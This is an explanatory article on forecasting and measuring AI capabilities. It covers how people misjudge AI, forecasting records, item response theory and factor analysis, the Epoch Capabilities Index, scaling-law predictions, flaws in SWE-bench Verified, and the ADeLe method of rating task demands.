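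About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, work that the researchers knew GPT-4 could do. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The figures looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants made the right recommendation, compared with 70.6% of those who had only GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the course.

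The consultants with GPT-4 also spent less time on the problem and wrote more persuasively. Among wrong recommendations, graders who had not seen the right answer still rated the AI-assisted arguments between 1.4 and 1.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, so a manager would have had trouble telling which reports to distrust.

The study has only one task of this kind, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail. One of them, Ethan Mollick, wrote in the One Useful Thing blog post *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that such a task had been hard to find. So the experiment shows how much harm an unnoticed weakness can do, but not how often consultants would encounter one. It also didn't measure what the consultants expected of GPT-4, so some may have had doubts but checked its work too little. The final version of the paper adds that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes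 out.

Studies have found that people misjudge AI even on tasks it can do well. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds on short tasks, but it saved 26 seconds on the difficult ones and no measurable time on the easy ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also misjudge how often they will use AI. Almost nobody said they would ask it for another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when they had the chance.

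### Practice, feedback and displayed confidence

Experience with a system does not guarantee good predictions. In their 2025 work on general scales, Zhou and colleagues cite a test by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether repeated feedback helps people predict AI performance. They made two sets of mathematics problems, one that people found easy and one that people found hard. Humans scored 78% on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while ChatGPT scored 66% on both. Participants gave each of 60 problems to a human or the AI, and after each one learned whether their choice had succeeded. At the end they chose who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to use humans for the easy set and AI for the hard set, but 34% of participants gave everything to the AI. They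 apparently assumed that because the AI beat people at hard problems, it must also beat them at easy ones.

That was the result when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers. When the researchers presented the same system as a "black box" with no human features, only 15% gave it everything, and the share who chose the best plan rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, it is encouraging that a change as easy as describing the system differently helped so much.

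People in the diagram experiment learned only a little from the examples they saw. Those who saw one error in ten bid 27 cents for the tool, and those who saw five bid 21 cents. If the tool had made errors at the same rate on the later tasks, the chance of the reward would have been worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 cents to the second. The comparison is rough because participants wrote their own instructions to the tool and could reasonably doubt their own skill as well as the tool.

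Training people to use AI doesn't necessarily teach them when to use it. The course slightly improved the consultants' work on the shoe, but those who took it did worse on the brand problem than those who had GPT-4 without the course. That difference is only weakly significant, so the course may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped people notice GPT-4's mistake.

A system could also show users how confident it is. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a language model's answer and could then revise their own. When they saw only the answer, their accuracy rose from 63% to 69% and their confidence in their own answers from 67% to 78%. When they also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and confidence from 69% to 85%. Seeing the model's confidence therefore made people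 a little more accurate but much more overconfident, with their final confidence about 15 points above their accuracy, compared with about 9 points when they saw only the answer.

A model can help people predict its performance better only if its confidence tracks its success. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam without solving them. The ratings identified the very hardest problems, but among the rest they had little to do with which ones the models got right. Adding irrelevant information hurt performance most on problems the model had rated easy.

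### Forecasts of progress

People's recent forecasts of what the next AI systems would be able to do have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still guessed too low, and so did Todd, who had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025.

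| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
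| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's but still far too low. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

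Leaders of AI companies erred in the other direction, though Todd calls them only slightly too optimistic. He says that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Eighteen months is three times as long as they predicted, which would matter a good deal to anyone planning around their predictions. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

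Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks minor, but it doubles the odds of success on a problem, and another step of about that size takes a system from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects equal gains in percentage points would predict 12%, and will keep guessing too low while scores are small.

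Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is less critical of one-year forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks. They underestimated results by 12.6 points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 points on a test of hacking skills, so their larger errors were again in the direction Todd describes.

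These are mostly forecasts of test scores, and high scores may not carry over to ordinary work. Using data from November 2026 on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found that AI completed much shorter tasks there than forecasts based on test scores had implied, and that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. Naam and Todd can both be right, because people underestimated how well AI would do on the tests, and those who assumed it would do as well on messier work overestimated it there.

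## Estimating abilities from the scores of many systems

A forecaster who wants firmer evidence than impressions can start from a table of test scores, with a row for each system and a column for each *benchmark* (a fixed set of items with an agreed scoring method). Most of the table is empty because nobody tests every system on every benchmark. But if enough systems have taken more than one benchmark, she can estimate each system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, and then predict the missing scores. The methods come from education and psychology, where examiners have long needed to compare pupils who took different exams.

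### Item response theory

In *item response theory*, the examiner gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a is the item's slope, meaning how sharply success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. Suppose a system has an ability of 1 and every item has a slope of 1.5. On an item of difficulty 0, the system's chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 82%. On an item of difficulty 1 it is 50%, and on an item of difficulty 2 it is 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)) = 18%. If the slope were 3, the first and last figures would be 95% and 5%.

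The Elo formula is the same curve, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty and a slope of about 0.0058. For multiple-choice items, examiners usually add a guessing term, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, c is 0.25, and the 18% chance on the hardest item becomes 39%.

Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so the examiner has to estimate both from the scores. The following invented example has two systems and three benchmarks. For simplicity, all the items in a benchmark are equally hard and every slope is 1.

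| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 73% | 50% | not tested |
| System B | not tested | 73% | 27% |

The natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), equals a(θ − b). For scores of 73%, 50% and 27%, these *log-odds* are 1, 0 and −1. System A is therefore one unit above benchmark 1 and level with benchmark 2. System B is one unit above benchmark 2 and one unit below benchmark 3. If the examiner puts benchmark 1 at 0, system A and benchmark 2 are both at 1, system B is at 2 and benchmark 3 is at 3. She can predict that system A would score 12% on benchmark 3 and system B would score 88% on benchmark 1.

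The comparison depends on benchmark 2, the only one both systems took. It also gives only the gaps between the numbers. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, so somebody has to choose where the scale starts, as well as how big a unit is. In a real table, no set of values fits every score exactly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit the scores best overall.

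### Why a few factors explain most scores

The method above gives each system a single ability, so it predicts that systems will finish in the same order on every benchmark, apart from chance. People assume something similar when they expect an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together. The prediction holds surprisingly well for whole benchmarks, as opposed to single questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings of systems on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

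Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained it by a single unobserved quantity, general intelligence. *Factor analysis* is the general form of this idea. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few *latent factors* (unobserved quantities inferred from the pattern of scores) plus an error that belongs to that benchmark alone:

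score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error

The weights are called *loadings*. A benchmark of mathematical word problems might have a loading of 0.6 on one factor and 0.5 on another. The calculation produces only these numbers, so researchers look at which benchmarks load heavily on a factor and name it accordingly, for example "reasoning".

*Principal component analysis* is closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from one system to the next, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that it has no error term. If a benchmark requires an odd answer format that trips up some systems, factor analysis can treat their lost marks as error, but principal component analysis includes them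 in the variation it summarises.

A few components account for most of the variation in scores because the scores are highly correlated. If ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.7 with each other, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 73% of the variation in standardised scores. If they correlate at 0.1, it accounts for only 19%. A large first component therefore summarises the correlations but doesn't explain where they come from.

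Scores on different tasks are correlated partly because models with more weights tend to do better at everything. Kearns studied 4,395 language models on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, and found an average correlation of 0.64 between scores on different kinds. After removing the part of each score that the model's size predicted, the average fell to 0.48. Release dates also contribute to the correlation. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a table that covers a long period will show higher correlations than one that covers a few months.

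The correlation that remains has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks, and developers who improve it raise performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each. Both would produce almost the same table of scores.

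The article examines the variation left over after the first component, which captured about half the variation in Epoch's data. Of the remaining components, only the second stood out from what random numbers would produce, and it barely did. Models with high values on the second component were good at using computers to carry out tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The article treats this as weak evidence for the contingent explanation.

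The difference matters to the housing manager because developers are unlikely to have trained a system specifically on repair letters. A system's general score should be a good guide to how it will handle them if the deep explanation is right, but may not be if the contingent explanation is right.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put systems and benchmarks on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

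expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The data contain no release dates or training costs, so the steady rise in the index over time is a finding and not an assumption.

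Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

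The same ten-point improvement in a model adds 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other, ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its level of difficulty, but it soon stops being useful as models improve. This helps explain why forecasters who think in percentage points are so often wrong.

The manager could treat her own letters as another benchmark. Suppose a system with an ECI of 130 handles 27% of them correctly, and one with an ECI of 150 handles 73%. The log-odds rise from −1 to 1 over 20 points, so the slope is 0.1 and the difficulty is 140. She can then expect a system with an ECI of 160 to handle 88% correctly, even if she has never used it. She needs at least two systems to fit the curve, but it will fit any two scores exactly, so she would need more to find out whether systems rank in the same order on her letters as on the benchmarks.

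Ho and colleagues found that the index accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They fitted the index to the same scores, so these figures measure how well it summarises known results rather than how well it predicts new ones.

They also tried predicting a measure outside the table, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length here means how long the task takes people. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. The median for single benchmarks was 62%. One benchmark, FrontierMath, reached 97%, but only about ten models had both measurements, so a high figure could easily arise by luck.

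The errors follow a pattern across fields and model families. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, whose mathematics scores are what one would expect from a model five points stronger overall.

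Some estimates are also much less certain than others. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them, which makes it hard to tell a very hard benchmark from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Epoch AI adds in its *FAQ* that a specialised model can get a low index despite being excellent in its own field, and that developers can train for popular benchmarks, which would make a model look more capable than it is.

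### From tested systems to untested ones

The index covers only models that already have several scores. Predicting what a model will do before anyone has tested it requires information available in advance, such as its *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers had long known that models improve smoothly with compute at predicting the next word of a text. Benchmark scores are harder to predict from compute, partly because some developers' models achieve much higher scores than others with the same compute.

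Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced *observational scaling laws* in 2024 to deal with this problem. As Kearns describes the method, they took the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks and reduced them to three principal components, which captured 96.7% of the variation, with the first alone capturing about 80%. Within a family of models, which a developer builds in the same way at different sizes, each component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Across all families, the score on a new benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as the components rise.

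Here is a simplified example with one component and invented numbers. A model trained with 10²² operations has a component value of 0, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 for models in the same family. On a new benchmark, existing models with values of 0 and 1 score 12% and 27%. Their log-odds are about −2 and −1, so a model with a value of 2 should have log-odds of about 0, which is a score of 50%. Before training a model in this family with 10²⁴ operations, a developer can therefore expect it to score about 50%.

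A model from another family might need three times as much compute to reach the same component value, but the researchers can still use it to work out how component values relate to scores on the new benchmark. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models only, and these curves predicted the scores of stronger models more accurately than compute or size alone did.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, estimate everything together instead of extracting components first. In their model, each family has its own starting level of ability, and the effects of size and training data are the same for all families:

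ability = family level + β₁ log(size) + β₂ log(data) + β₃ log(size) log(data)

One study uses mathematics, instruction following, common-sense reasoning and logical puzzles as its four abilities, and ties each to a benchmark assumed to measure only that ability. This makes the abilities easier to interpret than principal components. In data on 285 models, mathematical ability depended more on the amount of training data, and common sense more on the size of the model. Instruction following depended less on either, probably because models acquire much of it in a later stage of training.

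Their method also produces a range for each forecast. To test these ranges, they withheld the larger members of several families, such as the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, and calculated 95% prediction intervals for them. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. Most were narrow, but those for two benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of reasoning about stories, were much wider because performance on them did not rise steadily with size. An interval can contain the right answer simply because it is wide, so the result is better evidence of calibration than of accuracy. The test was also fairly easy because smaller members of the same families had stayed in the data, whereas a forecaster wouldn't know the starting level for a completely new family.

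Kearns proposed a different change, the *structured capabilities model*. It keeps the error term from factor analysis, so that peculiarities of one benchmark need not distort the estimated abilities. It also adds size as an influence on those abilities, to stop the largest factor from measuring little more than size. In an ordinary factor model of the 19 puzzles, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, while the two largest factors in the new model accounted for 41% and 36%.

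The size term seems to have made little difference. Kearns had also switched from raw scores to log-odds, and a version with log-odds but no size term produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The factors in the new model also still rose with size.

To test predictions, Kearns left out one kind of puzzle at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then related those abilities to scores on the omitted kind, using the lowest 80% of those scores, and predicted the highest 20%. The table gives the average squared error on the transformed scale, where lower is better.

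| Method | Error on the highest 20% of scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Size of the model alone | 3.561 |

Kearns's model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 puzzles, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap came from one kind of puzzle, which involved working out when events happened. The comparison with predictions based on size is more informative. Using a system's scores on other puzzles cut the error by 68% with Kearns's model and by 59% with observational scaling laws. But the better systems had already taken the other 18 puzzles, so the experiment shows how well one can predict a known system's score on a new task, not the scores of a system that doesn't exist yet.

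### A forecast for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, forecast how future systems would score on SWE-bench Verified. Each of the benchmark's 500 items gives a model a real bug report and the code of a Python program, and the model has to fix the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Apollo predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would pass 87% of the items, and that models with only basic supporting software would pass 54%.

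Apollo compared six ways of making such forecasts, using past data on 38 models. Some relied on the first principal component, as in observational scaling laws. For the final forecast, Apollo chose a similar method that needed only public information and used Elo ratings in place of that component. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Apollo predicted the best models' ratings from their release dates, then predicted benchmark scores from those ratings.

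Apollo's forecast of the best score was about six percentage points too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reported that the highest score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Most human forecasts of the period were too low, and some of the Apollo forecasters had feared that theirs was too, because almost all their data came from models that did not reason at length before answering.

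Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the gap. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to examine 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 items, had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One item's tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the fault report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not specified in the report. If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed items, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a forecast of 87% could not have come true.

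But models did pass some of the flawed tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible, and that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or fault reports from memory. The benchmark uses public code, which developers also use for training. If those 31 tasks are among the 82 flawed ones, the highest score a model could realistically achieve was nearer 90%, so 87% was possible.

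The flawed tests lower scores and the memorised answers raise them, so nobody can tell from the 80.9% how well the models could repair software. Apollo's forecast was moderately accurate as a prediction of the score. Apollo's central estimate for when the best agents would reach 90% was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The slower progress fits well within that interval.

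Broken items affect any estimate of ability based on benchmark scores. A curve that rises to 100% treats them as very hard items and predicts that better models will pass them. Switching to a new benchmark may not help. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

### When the set of systems changes

A more basic objection is that factors describe the differences within one group of systems, and the group keeps changing. Suppose every system in a table reads English perfectly. Reading explains none of the differences between their scores, so factor analysis finds no reading factor, even though every item requires reading. If someone adds ten systems trained only on Chinese, a reading factor will appear without any change in the original systems. A skill that every system lacks will be missing from the factors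 for the same reason.

The ADeLe Team, the group behind the general scales that Zhou and colleagues published, makes this argument against both factor analysis and the ECI. It points out that human abilities have a stable structure, which psychologists took decades to map with a wide variety of tests, whereas AI developers release new kinds of system every few months and researchers test them on whatever benchmarks are available. The team promotes a rival method, whose scales do not depend on other systems, but there is evidence for the instability it describes, since studies of language models have found between one and five factors. One of the earliest, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, found three, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. According to Kearns, the study covered only 29 models and its statistical fit was below the usual standard.

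Researchers have tried to make the factors more stable by anchoring them. Cai and colleagues tie each ability to a named benchmark, and Epoch fixes the values of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anchoring helps people compare results from one year to the next, but an ability tied to a mathematics benchmark may not be purely mathematical, because the benchmark also tests reading. Epoch's FAQ also says that other models' values may shift slightly as new results arrive, even if their own scores have not changed.

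A better reply is that a factor can be useful for prediction without matching any named skill. Kearns's experiment supports this, since scores on other puzzles predicted a model's missing score much better than its size did. But all those models came from the same public leaderboard, so the experiment can't show what would happen with a system built in a new way, which is the case the objection is about. Earlier data would have been a poor guide to the arrival of reasoning models, for example. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

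The ADeLe Team also argues that systems cannot have only one to three underlying capabilities if their abilities are as uneven as everyone says. This part of the argument is weaker because factors describe how systems differ from each other, while unevenness is variation in one system's performance from task to task. If every system were good at calculus and bad at counting the letters in a word, a single factor could still explain all the differences between them. Letter-counting would simply have a higher difficulty value than calculus. An average over a whole benchmark can also hide much of the unevenness among its items, as the flat forecast for the ten letters did.

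The meaning of the ECI's units is also disputed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the ECI's intervals depends on its modelling assumptions, just as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This makes no difference to predictions of benchmark scores. If someone stretched the upper half of the scale and redrew every benchmark's curve to match, each model's expected scores would stay the same. But it does affect forecasts that extend a trend. On the stretched scale, progress that now looks like a straight line would appear to speed up, and a forecaster who continued the new line would get a different answer from the same data.

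## Measuring one system against the demands of its tasks

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem of a changing set of systems by measuring one system at a time. They describe what each item requires, then look at how the system's success rate falls as the requirements rise. They published the method, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in *Nature* in April 2026, a year after the preprint.

The housing manager could use such measurements without trying any system on her letters. She would need a profile of the system, which somebody else could publish, and a description of her letters on the same scales.

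### Eighteen scales

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General capabilities (11) | attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, learning and abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | everyday life, natural sciences, applied sciences, formal sciences (such as mathematics), social sciences and humanities |
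| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality (how unlikely it is that the item has appeared in books, in tests or online), volume (how long a competent person needs to read and complete the task) |

Each scale has a *rubric*, a written guide that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three example items for each level. Level 0 means the item doesn't require the ability. For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket may be level 4 for modelling other minds, but it is level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

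Atypicality and volume are included because an item can be easy or hard for reasons unrelated to any skill. A model may solve a familiar item from memory. If an item contains ten simple sums and all ten answers must be right, a system that gets 95% of such sums right will pass only about 60% of the time, although no single sum needs more quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth measure, from 0 to 100, is how hard the answer is to guess. A question with four options scores 75.

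The researchers wanted a 4 on one scale to mean roughly the same as a 4 on another. For the knowledge scales, they matched levels 1 to 5 to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They used figures on how many people reach each stage to derive a rule of thumb for all the scales: about one person in 10^(level − 1) can solve an item at a given level. Everyone should be able to solve a level 1 item, one person in ten a level 2 item, and one in a thousand a level 4 item.

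Formally, an item is at level *l* if 10^*l* people is the smallest group that would contain at least one person with the right answer 95% of the time. (The paper has "highest" instead of "smallest", which must be a slip, because a larger group is always more likely to include such a person.) Level 3 therefore covers items that between 0.3% and 3% of people can solve.

Nobody has checked the levels by giving the items to people, and Zhou and colleagues leave that for future work. The question about Sally's marble suggests that the levels follow the rule only loosely. It is at level 4, so about one person in a thousand should get it right, yet most children can do so by the age of five. The researchers also want level 4 to be twice as demanding as level 2, which is a strong assumption without calibration.

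### Rating 16,108 items

The items came from 20 benchmarks, which the researchers found mainly in conference papers from 2024. They cover 63 kinds of task, from naming chemicals to working out the order of historical events. After removing items with doubtful answers, the researchers had 16,108 left.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated every item on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received one rubric and one item, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. The people who checked a sample usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so the full set would have taken one person at least 2,900 hours.

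Five people checked GPT-4o's work on 50 items per scale, with three of them rating each item. The researchers measured agreement as

agreement = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance of random ratings)

which is 1 if everyone gives the same level and 0 if the ratings differ as much as random numbers would. By convention, anything above 0.7 is good. The raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.83. They then discussed the items they had disagreed about most and settled on a single level for each. GPT-4o's agreement with these settled levels averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

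All five raters co-wrote the paper, so the check doesn't show how well outsiders would apply the rubrics. Agreement was also easy to reach on some scales. For modelling other minds, the raters and GPT-4o agreed on level 0 for more than half of the sample. GPT-4o also made some clear mistakes. For example, it gave a biology question about the results of fertilisation level 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the raters gave it 0.

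GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models the researchers tested, and one of the two that marked the answers. If it had rated items as demanding whenever it had trouble answering them, its own failures would have looked more predictable than they were. Zhou and colleagues checked whether its disagreements with the human raters correlated with its failures, and found almost no correlation on average. They also repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human raters nearly as well, at 0.83, and its ratings predicted the models' successes about as accurately. The second check is more convincing because it used the whole set of items.

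### From answers to an ability

Zhou and colleagues measure how much natural science Llama-3.1-405B, the largest of the Llama models, can handle. They keep an item only if none of its other demands is higher than its natural-science level. Otherwise, the model might fail an item at natural-science level 2 because the item also needs level-5 logic. The filter leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items, all at natural-science levels 2 to 5.

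They calculate Llama's success rate at each demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. This is the same curve as in item response theory, but with the item's demand on the horizontal axis. Llama's curve crosses 50% at level 4.3, so its ability on this scale is 4.3.

Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 items correctly. If a tester made 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, those items would make up about 99% of the test, and the average would fall almost to Llama's success rate at level 5, which is below 40%. Llama's ability would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same and the curve gives equal weight to every level with at least 100 items and less weight to levels with fewer.

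This is a real advantage over an average score, but the example makes it look greater than it is, because copies of the same items can't change the success rate at level 5. If Llama's success rate on new level 5 items were higher or lower than on the old ones, its measured ability would change even though neither Llama nor the mix of levels had. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues accept that the curves depend on which demands tend to occur together in their collection. So a system's measured ability still depends on the items, though not on which other systems are tested.

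The researchers calculate the ability as the area under the curve. If m is the level at which the curve crosses 50% and s is its slope, the area is

ability = ln(1 + exp(s × m)) / s

With a slope of 1 and a 50% crossing at level 4.3, the area is 4.31, so the two definitions nearly agree. They differ for weak systems, whose curves start well below 100%. With a slope of 0.5 and a 50% crossing at level 1, the area is 1.95, almost twice that level. The lowest abilities in a profile therefore somewhat overstate what the system can do.

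### Comparing a profile with a task

Once a system has a profile, an observer can compare it with the demands of a new item. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item whose demands on the same four scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system falls two levels short on the second scale. A comparison of totals would hide this shortfall and suggest that the system will succeed, because its abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5.

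| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of success on this scale alone, with a slope of 1 | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The observer should expect the system to fail, and she can identify which ability is too low. Raising the second ability from 2 to 4 would increase the chance of success on that scale from 12% to 50%, while raising the third from 4 to 5 would hardly help. This reasoning assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. That is plausible for logic and medical knowledge, but less so for two kinds of reasoning that could each solve the same puzzle.

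The *Nature* paper uses a real model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 14 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. The model's abilities are 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for learning and abstraction. The table shows its scores on four benchmarks that people use to test reasoning.

| Benchmark | Reasoning demands | Knowledge demands | Score |
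|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0 to 2 | low | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | mostly 3, some 4 | high in mathematics | 61.8% |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | around 3 | high in several sciences | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | mostly 4, some 5 | high in mathematics | 13.3% |

The profile shows that the model's abilities are far above what GSM8K requires and close to what OlymMATH Hard requires, which explains why it scores higher on the first than on the last. A reader who saw only one of these scores might conclude that the model can reason or that it can't, depending on the score. Zhou and colleagues add that the model's GSM8K score would hardly change if its quantitative reasoning fell to 3, but would drop sharply if it fell to 1.

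The profile explains less well why the last score is so low. A model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 should solve slightly more than half of the items at level 4, but this one solved 13.3%. Most of these items make several demands at about level 4 at once. If the model had to meet the three reasoning demands independently, with chances of 62%, 57% and 55%, it would meet all three about 20% of the time. That is much closer to the actual score, but it means that an ability of 4.3 doesn't give a 50% chance on a level-4 item if the item is demanding in other ways too.

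### What benchmarks test

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its makers intended. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark *sensitive* to an ability if its items cover a wide range of levels on that ability's scale, with a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it *specific* if its mean level is below 2 on the scale of every ability it isn't supposed to test. None of the 20 benchmarks was both specific and sensitive to every ability it was supposed to test. Here are five of them.

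| Benchmark | Supposed to test | Sensitive to | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | logical reasoning | knowledge of applied and social sciences | 73.5% |
| MedCalcBench | medical calculation | attention and scanning | 88.0% |
| TempReason | reasoning about when events happened | everyday knowledge | 71.2% |
| SAT | critical thinking and problem-solving | atypicality | 98.3% |
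| OmniMath | olympiad mathematics | logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information | 34.4% |
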